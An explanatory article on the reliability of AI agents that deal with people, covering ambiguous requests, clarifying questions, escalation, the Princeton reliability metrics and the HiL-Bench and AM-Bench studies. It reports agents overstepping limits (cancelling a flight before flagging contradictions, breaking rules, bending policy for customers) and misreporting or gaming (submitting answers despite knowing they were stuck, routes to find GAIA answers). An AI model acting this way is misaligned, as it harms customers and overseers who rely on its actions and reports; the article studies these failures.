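# Reliability of AI systems that deal with people: context, ambiguity, adaptation and escalation

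## What reliability means when a system deals with people

Reliability is an engineering term for how likely a machine or a program is to keep doing its job. The term now also covers human-facing AI systems, which take input from people in conversation and affect those people through their answers or actions. Examples include customer service assistants, medical chatbots and coding tools. Some are agents, which use software tools to take actions over several steps, such as issuing a refund or editing a file. Nearly all run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece.

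Developers mostly grade these systems on task correctness, meaning whether the final answer or end state matches the one a test or policy specifies. A system can score well and still be unreliable. It may guess when it should ask, miss what a person's situation implies, agree with a person's mistake, or carry on when a human should take over.

### One request and two open orders

A customer of an online shop writes "cancel my order" to a support agent. Her account shows two open orders, a pair of boots and a birthday present. Nothing else in the conversation shows which one she means, and the agent has a tool that cancels orders permanently.

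Her message is an ambiguous instruction because it has two reasonable readings that lead to different actions. It belongs to the broader category of underspecified instructions, which lack information needed to do what the person wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context do not determine a single intended course of action. The same three words can therefore be clear in another conversation. If she had written a minute earlier that the boots were the wrong size, the system would not need to ask what she meant.

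The agent can pick an order and cancel it without comment, or state an assumption and proceed ("I have cancelled the boots"). It can ask her a clarifying question. It can abstain, which means declining to act because it lacks the information, ability or authority. Or it can escalate, passing the decision or the whole conversation to a human.

Studies draw the lines between these responses differently, which makes their "abstention rates" hard to compare. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a clarifying question as a form of abstention but gives no credit to an agent that stops silently. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on questions without a single good answer, also accepts a reply that answers every reading of an ambiguous question. Covering every reading works for questions but not for actions, since a user who asks an agent to cancel one of two orders does not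 want both cancelled.

The evidence for stating an assumption and going ahead is weaker than one might expect. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three "deep research" agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations, on research questions with details removed. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. In three of four conditions, those runs lost more quality than the runs in which the agent showed no sign of noticing. This is probably because agents flag the worst gaps and overlook the mild ones, as the paper itself suggests, so the comparison does not prove that stating an assumption does damage. It does suggest that a disclaimer is a poor substitute for the missing fact. When the system has already cancelled an order, the disclaimer also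 comes too late to prevent the harm.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for teams of people and agents, uses a nearly identical situation as an example. Its agent sends a human a short question with fixed options and a default that applies if no answer comes in time. When a cancellation is irreversible, the obvious default is to cancel neither order.

Now suppose she wanted to cancel the boots. An agent that picks an order at random cancels the boots half the time, and when it does, it gets full marks on a test that compares the final database with the correct one. An agent that asks which order she means, and cancels the boots when she answers, gets the same marks. Worse, an agent that always cancels the older order may pass this test on every run and then fail every customer who meant the newer one.

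### The engineering definition and what it presupposes

The standard definition of reliability is older than any of these systems. Lyu, in *Chapter 1* of a handbook on software reliability engineering, defines it as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment, and IEEE's *Software Reliability* uses nearly the same wording today. In an example from the University of Washington's *Software reliability* notes, a system might have a reliability of 0.96 over one week of use by an expert, meaning a 96% chance of getting through the week without a failure. The figure would not apply if the user were a novice.

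Lyu allows the period to be measured in units other than clock time, such as program runs. For a support agent, the natural unit is the conversation. Even a small failure rate per conversation makes a failure likely over many conversations. If each conversation has a 99% chance of going without failure, and failures are independent, the chance of a hundred in a row without failure is about 37%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition assumes a defined failure, a known pattern of demands and bounded operating conditions, and argues that AI agents currently have none of these. All three are even harder to establish when a system converses with people.

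In Lyu's account, a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. That definition is good enough for a telephone exchange, where a dropped call is unambiguous. But the customer whose boots the agent cancelled by luck perceives no failure, and a customer whom the agent correctly refuses a refund may perceive one. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested wrote answers that drifted away from what the user needed, but their citations supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader could easily mistake such a report for a good one. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count even a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning.

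The pattern of demands on a program is called its operational profile, a list of the operations it may have to perform, each with its probability. An engineer can draw one up for a telephone switch, but has no such list for people who can type whatever they like and often send a request before they have finished working it out. Over two weeks, Wen and colleagues collected 203 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers who had reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 pairs, the final query added information, most often about the question's scope, such as a period or a population. The sample is tiny and includes only questions that needed rewording. Still, these demands depended on the system's previous answer, and no fixed list of probabilities captures that dependence. The usual benchmarks for such agents contain only fully specified questions.

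Operating conditions also change over time. The shop changes its returns policy, the vendor replaces the model, and customers who have lost a birthday present start typing order numbers. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence goes out of date, so when a prompt, model, tool or policy changes, someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

A shop could still use the classical definition of reliability for a narrow service. It could specify cancellation requests in English and one version of the model, and count as a failure any cancellation that the customer had not confirmed. But the same agent will also receive messages about bereavement, fraud and a parcel that the neighbour took, which this definition would not cover.

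### Four properties and their opposite failures

Four properties cover most of what the definition leaves open. A system can have too much or too little of each, so developers cannot simply maximize them.

Use of human context means drawing on what the person has said and what the system can see of their situation to work out what a request implies. An agent that uses too little context asks the customer which order she means just after she has complained about the boots. An agent can also rely on context too much and treat a weak clue as fact. It might infer that she wants to keep the boots because they cost more, and cancel the present instead. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found a version of this second error in question answering. When they gave models retrieved documents along with an ambiguous question, the models became better able to answer but even less likely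 to ask what the user meant.

Of these properties, researchers have most directly measured how a system handles ambiguous or underspecified instructions. An agent that asks too few questions acts on guesses, but people soon stop using one that asks needless questions, such as which order a customer means when the customer has only one. Liu and colleagues designed a test that rewards neither extreme. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act on one and hold back on the other, and a pair counts only if the agent gets both right. Always acting or always refusing therefore scores zero, and a policy that chooses at random without reading the task cannot score above 25%.

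Seventeen models took the test in the first half of 2026, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. In the category closest to the two orders, ambiguous actions, no model scored above 53.3%, though that result rests on only 30 to 39 pairs with one run each. A model that completed the acting half of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back correctly on the other half. This pattern can change, since newer models in the Claude and Gemini families improved mainly through better restraint, but it shows that general skill does not guarantee restraint.

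Part of the trouble is that models can fail to act on ambiguity they are able to recognise. Su and Cardie report that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer the same sort of question directly.

Adaptation is changing behaviour to fit a particular user's knowledge, needs or preferences. A system that adapts too little might explain a customs form to a first-time sender in the terms it would use with a freight agent. Too much adaptation is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. A system fails a customer if it agrees when she wrongly insists that the shop refunds worn boots.

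An agent can escalate too late, too often, or with a poorly prepared request. One that never escalates will eventually make a decision that belonged to a manager, while one that escalates everything does little more than relay messages, at greater expense. The right rate depends on how much harm an error would do compared with how much of a person's time escalation would take. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of joint human and agent work, lists good reasons to involve a person, including information that only the person holds, preferences missing from the first instruction, and authority to decide. Timing matters as much as frequency. Liu and colleagues saw seven models cancel a flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

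The handoff is the transfer itself, including what the human learns about the case so far. *CHAP* specifies that it should include a summary, the current status, the next action, whatever blocks progress and the policies in force. If a customer has to explain both orders again from the beginning, the system has escalated the case without a proper handoff. The protocol also treats the abstention rate as a diagnostic, since a high rate may point to missing tools or unclear policies rather than an overly cautious agent.

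### What the word should cover

Researchers disagree about whether all this is reliability. Rabanser and colleagues use the word narrowly, for measurable behaviour under ordinary variation and accidental faults. They use twelve metrics to cover consistency across runs, robustness to rewording, predictable failure and bounded harm. They leave out value alignment, and they avoid the word "trustworthiness" because it brings in fairness, transparency and privacy, but they list trust, communicating uncertainty and designing handoffs as open research questions. Their narrow definition lets two laboratories compute the same metrics and compare results, which would be hard if reliability covered every good quality of a system.

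Pan and colleagues, who come from reliability engineering, apply the term to the whole deployed system, including its permissions, tools and human oversight. In their view, an agent that finds its reasoning unsupported and abstains or escalates has performed reliably.

A different solution is to treat collaboration as a separate quality. *RealCLI* (2026), which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, scores collaboration on five dimensions, including whether the user can redirect the agent mid-task and whether the agent reports risks and progress accurately. Some of this overlaps with the narrow list (accurate reporting is close to predictability), but repeating identical runs does not test how an agent responds when a user changes her mind halfway through.

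Whether a system is reliable depends on what counts as a failure. If failure means departing from a specification, an agent that always cancels the older of a customer's two orders is consistent, robust to rewording and, on a test where the older order happens to be the right one, flawless. If failure means not doing what the customer needed, the same agent is right only about half the time. The narrow measures are still necessary, because an agent that asks which order to cancel one day and guesses the next is no use either. But for the people a system deals with, reliability is better defined broadly, as how dependably the system behaves across runs, wordings, users and situations, including when it fails.

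### Basic measures and terms

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent reports 90% confidence on each of a hundred cancellations, about ninety should be correct.

Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank successes above failures. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot be used to choose which cases to send to a human. Escalation by confidence threshold therefore requires discrimination, which good calibration does not guarantee.

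Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that picks between two orders at random, pass@3 is 87.5% and pass^3 is 12.5%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate three solutions and keep the one that works, but pass^k is the better measure for customer service, where a single failed attempt can cancel the wrong order.

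Most tests of conversation rely on a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. In τ-bench, a customer service test that Rabanser and colleagues draw on, that model receives a persona and a goal, and the agent succeeds only if the final database matches the target. This is cheap and repeatable, but the simulated customer starts with a goal already written down, which real customers often do not have. Grading only the end state also misses much of the conversation. *AgentWorld* (2026) gave the same bill-payment task to simulated users with different temperaments. In single runs, the impatient user finished in 3 steps, while the anxious one used all 15 allowed and got a lower overall score from the judging model (0.76 against 0.91). In a separate set of repeated runs scored on the end state, pass^8 was a perfect 1.00 for both.

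Finally, in augmentation a human reviews the output before it takes effect, while in automation it takes effect directly. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations on a five-level scale, from the AI handling a task alone to continuous human involvement. In the example of the two orders, a clerk who reviews the proposed cancellation can catch a wrong amount or a breach of policy, but he sees the same two orders and three words as the system and can't supply the missing fact, which only the customer has.

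## The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied their twelve reliability metrics to agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026. Accuracy rose steeply over that period, while reliability, by their measure, improved only a little. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, corrects a mistake in one of the metrics, so some figures from the earlier preprint no longer hold.

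### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The group surveyed how engineers judge reliability in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking, and found four concerns that kept recurring.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. Outcome consistency measures whether it gets the same result, success or failure, each time. A second metric compares the mix of actions it takes, a third compares their order, and a fourth measures how much its cost and running time vary.

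The study measures robustness to three disturbances separately: tool failures, changes in data format, and reworded requests. Each metric is the agent's accuracy under the disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

An agent is predictable if people can use its stated confidence to tell when it will fail. The three metrics for predictability are calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines the first two by squaring the gap between confidence and outcome. If an agent reports 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

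In this study, safety means only that failures do limited damage. The two safety metrics are the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule and the severity of the violations in the remaining tasks.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score alone to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, such as those of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Instead, they treat any drop in safety as a breach of a hard limit. Princeton's *Methodology* gives a second reason for excluding safety, which is that breaking a rule is a different kind of behaviour from performing a task unreliably.

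Reporting safety separately only partly solves the problem. The safety score is based on the frequency of violations multiplied by their average severity, so the agent that causes catastrophes 1% of the time would still score 0.99. Anyone deciding whether to deploy it would have to look at the individual violations.

### A simulated airline customer

The group ran its agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. A program checks each short answer against the correct one. The agent does not interact with anyone while it works.

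τ-bench, with its simulated customers, is closer to the support desk. One of them might want to move to an earlier flight. The agent has the company's rules and a set of tools for looking up and changing records. It might ask for a booking number, find the reservation, check whether the rules allow a change, and then make it. The grade then depends only on whether the final database matches the target. τ-bench also introduced pass^k, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a later test of agents under faults.

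The Princeton group used only the airline half of τ-bench, and only 26 of its 50 tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. Removing these tasks noticeably improved calibration, since an agent that confidently solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, also describes three ways agents could find the correct answers to GAIA, including through online copies of the benchmark. The group blocked all three for the final version.

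Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the computation and server load. Agents that perform best with some randomness may be less consistent than these tests suggest.

For the rewording test, the model GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of every instruction in the way people type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. For the format test, the researchers renamed data fields and reformatted values, for example changing "14:00" to "2:00 PM". For the fault test, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. In the published pseudocode, however, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only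 about a tenth of the faults remain after these retries, so an agent would meet an error on only roughly 2% of its calls.

After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the transcripts for rule violations. The paper acknowledges that using a language model as a judge has reliability problems of its own.

### Scoring consistency

Outcome consistency is calculated from p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. The score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. If the agent succeeds in three of five runs, p is 0.6 and the score is 0.2², or 0.04. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and either five successes or none gives a score of 1.

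The preprint's formula overstated the variation between runs and gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% using that formula. The tracker's scores under the corrected formula range from 0.55 to 0.87.

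The metric measures only whether runs agree, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. Suppose two agents are each right 60% of the time. One always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, which gives it a score of 1. The other succeeds in 60% of its runs on every task and scores 0.04. If an airline found that the first agent always fails on group bookings, it could send those to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. Dividing the work this way wouldn't help with the second agent, because it is equally likely to fail on any task. But until someone discovers the first agent's pattern, a customer with a group booking will get the wrong result however often she tries.

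The score also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs, because random outcomes sometimes agree. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.20 on average over five runs and 0.33 over three, although its true consistency is zero.

### What the agents did

The tracker has separate pages for individual models on the airline tasks. The table compares an early small model with two recent models, using Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

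| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Runs without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

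These are small samples. The percentages fit 78 runs per model, or three for each of the 26 tasks, better than the 130 that five runs per task would give. If that is right, GPT-5.5's consistency score means that 21 tasks came out the same way every time. Its accuracy then implies that it succeeded on all three runs for 18 or 19 tasks (a pass^3 of around 70%) and at least once for 23 or 24 (a pass@3 of around 90%). On the five inconsistent tasks, a traveller would get what they asked for on some attempts and not on others.

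Failing the same task every time also raises a model's consistency score. Claude 3 Haiku got four in five requests wrong but still scored 0.76 for consistency, not far below GPT-5.5. By the same arithmetic, it failed at least 16 tasks in all three runs.

Accuracy almost quadrupled between these two models, while overall reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.89. More than four-fifths of that gain came from the Brier score, which measures how well an agent's confidence matches its actual success. Most of the rest came from consistency, which is how similarly an agent does the same job each time. Robustness was slightly lower in the newer model.

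Across both benchmarks combined, the tracker's 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. Reliability seems to vary so little partly because of the scale, on which an agent that fails five tasks in six still gets 0.69. The scale less easily explains why reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. τ-bench's airline tasks offer a limited set of actions, which may make steady behaviour easier, whereas two runs on the open web can diverge in many more ways.

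Agents usually chose similar actions from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and does not always pick the same one.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, though this must be partly because the fault test was mild. Their scores varied more when tasks were reworded, from 0.76 to 0.96 across both benchmarks. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks when the simulated customer typed casually, but several lost a good deal on GAIA, because a slightly different reading of a question can start a different web search and the error grows from there. The metric compares total accuracy before and after rewording, so an agent can get a perfect score even if the new wording makes it fail one customer instead of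 another.

Calibration clearly improved in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude family. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80%, scored only 0.54 for discrimination, barely above chance. Even the improvement on τ-bench is uncertain, because GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 is based on about 16 failed runs, and a caption in the paper describes most models' confidence on these tasks as useless for picking out errors, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions.

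On the airline tasks, the judge looked for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and agents that let a customer talk them out of the rules. Wrong amounts, such as a refund larger than the fare, were the most common violation across the models. The newest models broke rules far less often than the old ones, and serious violations were rare. GPT-5.5 still broke a rule in about one run in sixteen. Claude 3 Haiku did so in almost two-thirds of its runs yet had an overall reliability of 0.70, so the overall score is a poor measure of safety on its own.

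### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Measuring reliability separately might seem pointless if models keep improving, because a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, and its confidence scores would be accurate if they were always 100%.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The tracker gives this some support. An agent with an accuracy of 50.3% has a reliability score of 0.80, while one with an accuracy of 52.8% has a score of 0.73. The most reliable agent has an accuracy of 74.6%, lower than that of three others.

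In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say they think agents working autonomously in high-stakes settings need an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of failures stops mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They concede that a straight line through their own results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect slower progress because each tenfold reduction in unreliability should be about as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, would take as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

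The final version added four newer models, and the group reads the results as continuing the same pattern, in which accuracy rose clearly and reliability changed much less. That reading is convincing for GAIA, but less so for the airline tasks if progress is measured by how much unreliability falls, as it is in the blog post. On those tasks, the failure rate fell by about half from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, and the distance from a perfect reliability score fell by about two-fifths, so reliability improved nearly as much as accuracy.

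The Brier-based score overlaps with accuracy. An agent that always claimed complete confidence would score exactly the same on both, so some of the gain in "reliability" is accuracy counted again. Outcome consistency overlaps less with accuracy, and its distance from a perfect score shrank by only about a sixth. On this evidence, greater capability has improved agents' confidence scores much more than their consistency.

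Twenty-six tasks would be too few to settle the matter anyway. If an agent completed 78 independent runs without failing, its true failure rate could still be almost 4%. Showing 99.9% accuracy would take around 3,000 runs without a failure. The tracker's newest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026, so the results do not cover models released since.

### What the tests leave out

A perfect score on these tasks would not show how an agent handles an incomplete request from a person. The paraphrases test only wording, since GPT-4o was instructed to keep all the original information. One of the published examples lost information anyway. A traveller's three checked bags became "a few bags with me---three total", which could mean hand luggage. A careful agent would have good reason to ask about this, although the example comes from a different style of paraphrase than the one used for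 the main results.

The task set also excludes ambiguity. According to Princeton's *Benchmark*, the group left out faulty tasks, including some with ambiguous or underspecified descriptions. This was sensible for a test that grades the final database, because an ambiguous request has no single correct end state. But such a test therefore omits cases like the customer with two open orders who writes "cancel my order".

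Agents on τ-bench can question the simulated customer and often have to, but none of the twelve metrics scores the questions. An agent gets no credit for noticing that it needs to ask, and it isn't penalized for asking five questions when one would do, as long as the database ends up right.

The study measures adaptation only through its rule against bending policy, which an agent breaks if it gives in to emotional appeals or believes a false claim of authority. This covers only the form of sycophancy that costs the company money. An agent that agreed with a customer's mistake about her booking would lose marks only if the mistake ended up in the database or led the agent to break a rule.

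Escalation and handoff have no metric either. The paper's example of compliance is a hypothetical airline that requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500, but none of the four rules the group evaluated is about involving a human. The confidence scores do not fill this gap, because the agent reports them only after it has acted. If an agent reports 40% confidence after cancelling a flight, the airline knows to check for damage, but the same score reported beforehand could have prevented the cancellation.

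The group lists much of this as future research. One open question is how an agent should communicate uncertainty to people who are not experts. It could give a percentage or a label such as "low confidence", or it could signal uncertainty through behaviour, by offering alternatives or asking a clarifying question. Only studies with real users can show which of these leads people to rely on an agent when they should. Another question is how to divide control. An organization might delegate tasks on which an agent is consistent and safe, and put a human checkpoint before critical decisions in tasks where its failures are hard to predict. It is still unclear how to structure the handoff at that checkpoint. In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues call collaboration between agents and people "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". Measuring how agents ask clarifying questions, which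 is only one part of that collaboration, requires a test that deliberately withholds information and gives the agent someone who can supply it.

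## HiL-Bench and whether coding agents ask for missing information

Scale AI released HiL-Bench, the Human-in-the-Loop Benchmark, in April 2026 to test whether coding agents ask for missing information. Its tasks are programming jobs that leading models can already do, but with a few necessary facts removed. The agent has a tool for asking a human about them. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found that models solved 75–89% of the tasks when given every fact, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

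Scale sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it stands to gain if models turn out to lack a skill that more data could teach. That is a reason to examine how the test works and what other groups have found since.

### A task with facts missing

Half of the 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent repairs a large existing codebase until hidden tests pass. The other half come from BIRD, in which it turns a plain-English question into a SQL database query. Trained annotators planted three to five "blockers" in each task, 1,131 in all. Of these blockers, 42% are missing values that the agent needs, 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are pairs of contradictory instructions.

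One database task in HiL-Bench is to count "quick pit stops", but the task doesn't define quick. The agent can inspect the tables, read notes on what the columns mean and search a store of business definitions, but the annotators keep the threshold only in a hidden register. The agent can pick a plausible number of seconds and write a query that runs without an error, or it can use a tool to ask how many seconds count as quick. A separate language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the question with the register and returns the exact threshold if it finds a match. If the agent asks something vague, such as what it should know about pit stops, the tool returns "irrelevant question". Once the agent has the threshold, it continues until it reaches the next gap. The task has at least two more, and the agent has to fill them all to get the query right.

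Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers when it could read the database questions and ask about them but had no access to the databases, compared with 63% when it had access.

The annotators also had to make each blocker realistic, with one definite answer that the agent could not guess or find by searching. They rejected gaps with a conventional answer, such as how many times a program should retry a failed connection, since an experienced developer would guess three. As a check, the researchers kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without the tool and that at least one model passed nearly 90% of the time when given all the answers.

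### Scoring the questions

Pass rates alone would reward an agent that asks about everything, so HiL-Bench also scores the agent's questions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that the tool classifies as relevant to at least one blocker. Recall is the share of the task's blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

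Suppose two agents get the same task with four blockers. The first asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different blocker. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4, so its Ask-F1 is 0.67. The second asks twenty questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its precision is 4/20 and its recall is 1, so its Ask-F1 is 0.33.

The quiet agent scores twice as high but will fail the task, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. The chatty agent has all the information it needs. Whether sixteen wasted questions are worse than a failed task depends on how burdensome the questions are and how much harm the failure does, and Ask-F1 accounts for neither. It also counts a question as relevant even if it repeats an earlier one, so an agent that asked each of four good questions in five different ways would get a perfect score.

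### The drop from full to partial information

The table gives the results by model. The pass rates are pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts).

| Model and task type | Pass rate, all facts given | Pass rate, must ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 87% | 5% | 1.0 | 25% | 15% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, SQL | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 38% | 23% | 29% |
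| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 89% | 34% | 6.6 | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 91% | 38% | 4.5 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 72% | 3% | 1.5 | 69% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, software | 64% | 2% | 1.8 | 61% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 88% | 7% | 2.7 | 57% | 38% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 12% | 4.7 | 28% | 36% | 28% |

Every model found less than 40% of the blockers in the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much general engineering practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution without detecting it, whereas a missing business definition is easier to detect. A low Ask-F1 did not always mean a low pass rate on the software tasks, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models and the highest pass rate.

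Scale's later figures look a little better. In the May 2026 post *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) put the pass rate at 80–90% with full information and said that agents "top out at around 30%" when they have to ask. Most of the difference from the earlier 4–24% arises because that range runs from the worst of four models to the best, while the 30% refers only to the best. The best model had probably changed as well. Claude Opus 4.7 led the leaderboard of Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early June 2026 with 27.7%, which rounds to about 30%. Rounding or newer models may also explain why the bottom of the full-information range rose from 75% to 80%.

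Claude Opus 4.6 (24.3%), GLM-5.1 (21.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (20.3%) followed Opus 4.7 on that leaderboard. Scale ranks all four models joint first because the margins of error are about five points either way. GPT-5.4 scored 9.3% and GPT-5.3-Codex 3.7%. These scores are for the best of three attempts, so someone who runs the agent once should expect less.

### How much of the gap is a matter of settings

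The leaderboard runs every model in the same harness, the software around a model that manages its instructions and tools. Trinh and colleagues also tried the tasks in products that programmers use. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Some of these products strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent starts writing code.

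The researchers then added a tool for asking questions and rewrote the instructions. When they told Codex that it must ask and would fail if it didn't, it went from 7% to 53% and asked 4.7 questions per run, up from 0.5. The same changes helped Claude Code far less, and its best result was 15%.

Codex improved this much after a change of instructions and tools, so it was evidently already able to ask questions and use the answers. Much of the gap therefore looks like behavior that its makers or users can change. But the instructions that worked also suit the test. They told the agent not to rely on anything it inferred from the codebase, which is good advice in HiL-Bench because the codebase never contains the missing information. In ordinary work it often does, and the same rule would lead the agent to ask many needless questions. HiL-Bench is poorly suited to detecting that problem because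 every task contains at least three things worth asking about.

### How different models fail

Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failures by type. The GPT models asked least often and mostly failed by acting confidently on a wrong belief. In one run, GPT-5.4 had notes that the production database had no column called "economic_resilience". It matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column anyway and ran the query.

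Claude Opus 4.6 did not always act on the problems it noticed. It explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as other models, but often never took the decisive step. In nine of the twenty database failures where it pursued the wrong objective or made something up (45%), it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The percentage is uncertain because the sample is small, but no other model in the test stated outright that a task was infeasible.

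Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, many of them too broad, and far fewer on software tasks. Having the tool made it less likely to stall on database tasks and more likely to act, though its actions were often wrong.

The paper treats these patterns as stable properties of each model family. Scale's own later work makes that doubtful. GPT-5.5 tended to ask early when run in the leaderboard's harness, but in Codex it explored for longer before asking, and it also failed differently.

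### Tests by other groups

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of whether agents are also reluctant to ask on tasks other than Scale's. It took 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and added six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. It ran five models (two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, three times each, for 20,160 runs in total. Success required finishing the task without breaking any of its rules.

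With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Success fell to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous, 12.5% when it was missing, and 19.4% when context was missing, such as which data source to use. Yet in three of the four harnesses, the agents asked for clarification in only about 10% of runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. How often they asked depended more on the harness than on the model. The GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the two lowest with incomplete ones.

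Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result under complete instructions. This would raise the success rate with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%. The estimate is probably too high, since it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information.

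When constraints were missing, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke a rule every time they finished. The option to ask questions would hardly have helped, because the agents seldom asked. Their resulting score of zero is harsh, since the rules were unstated (a ban on opening certain protected files, for example) and few people would think to ask about a prohibition they had no reason to suspect. Still, the result means that whoever deploys an agent has to write the prohibitions down.

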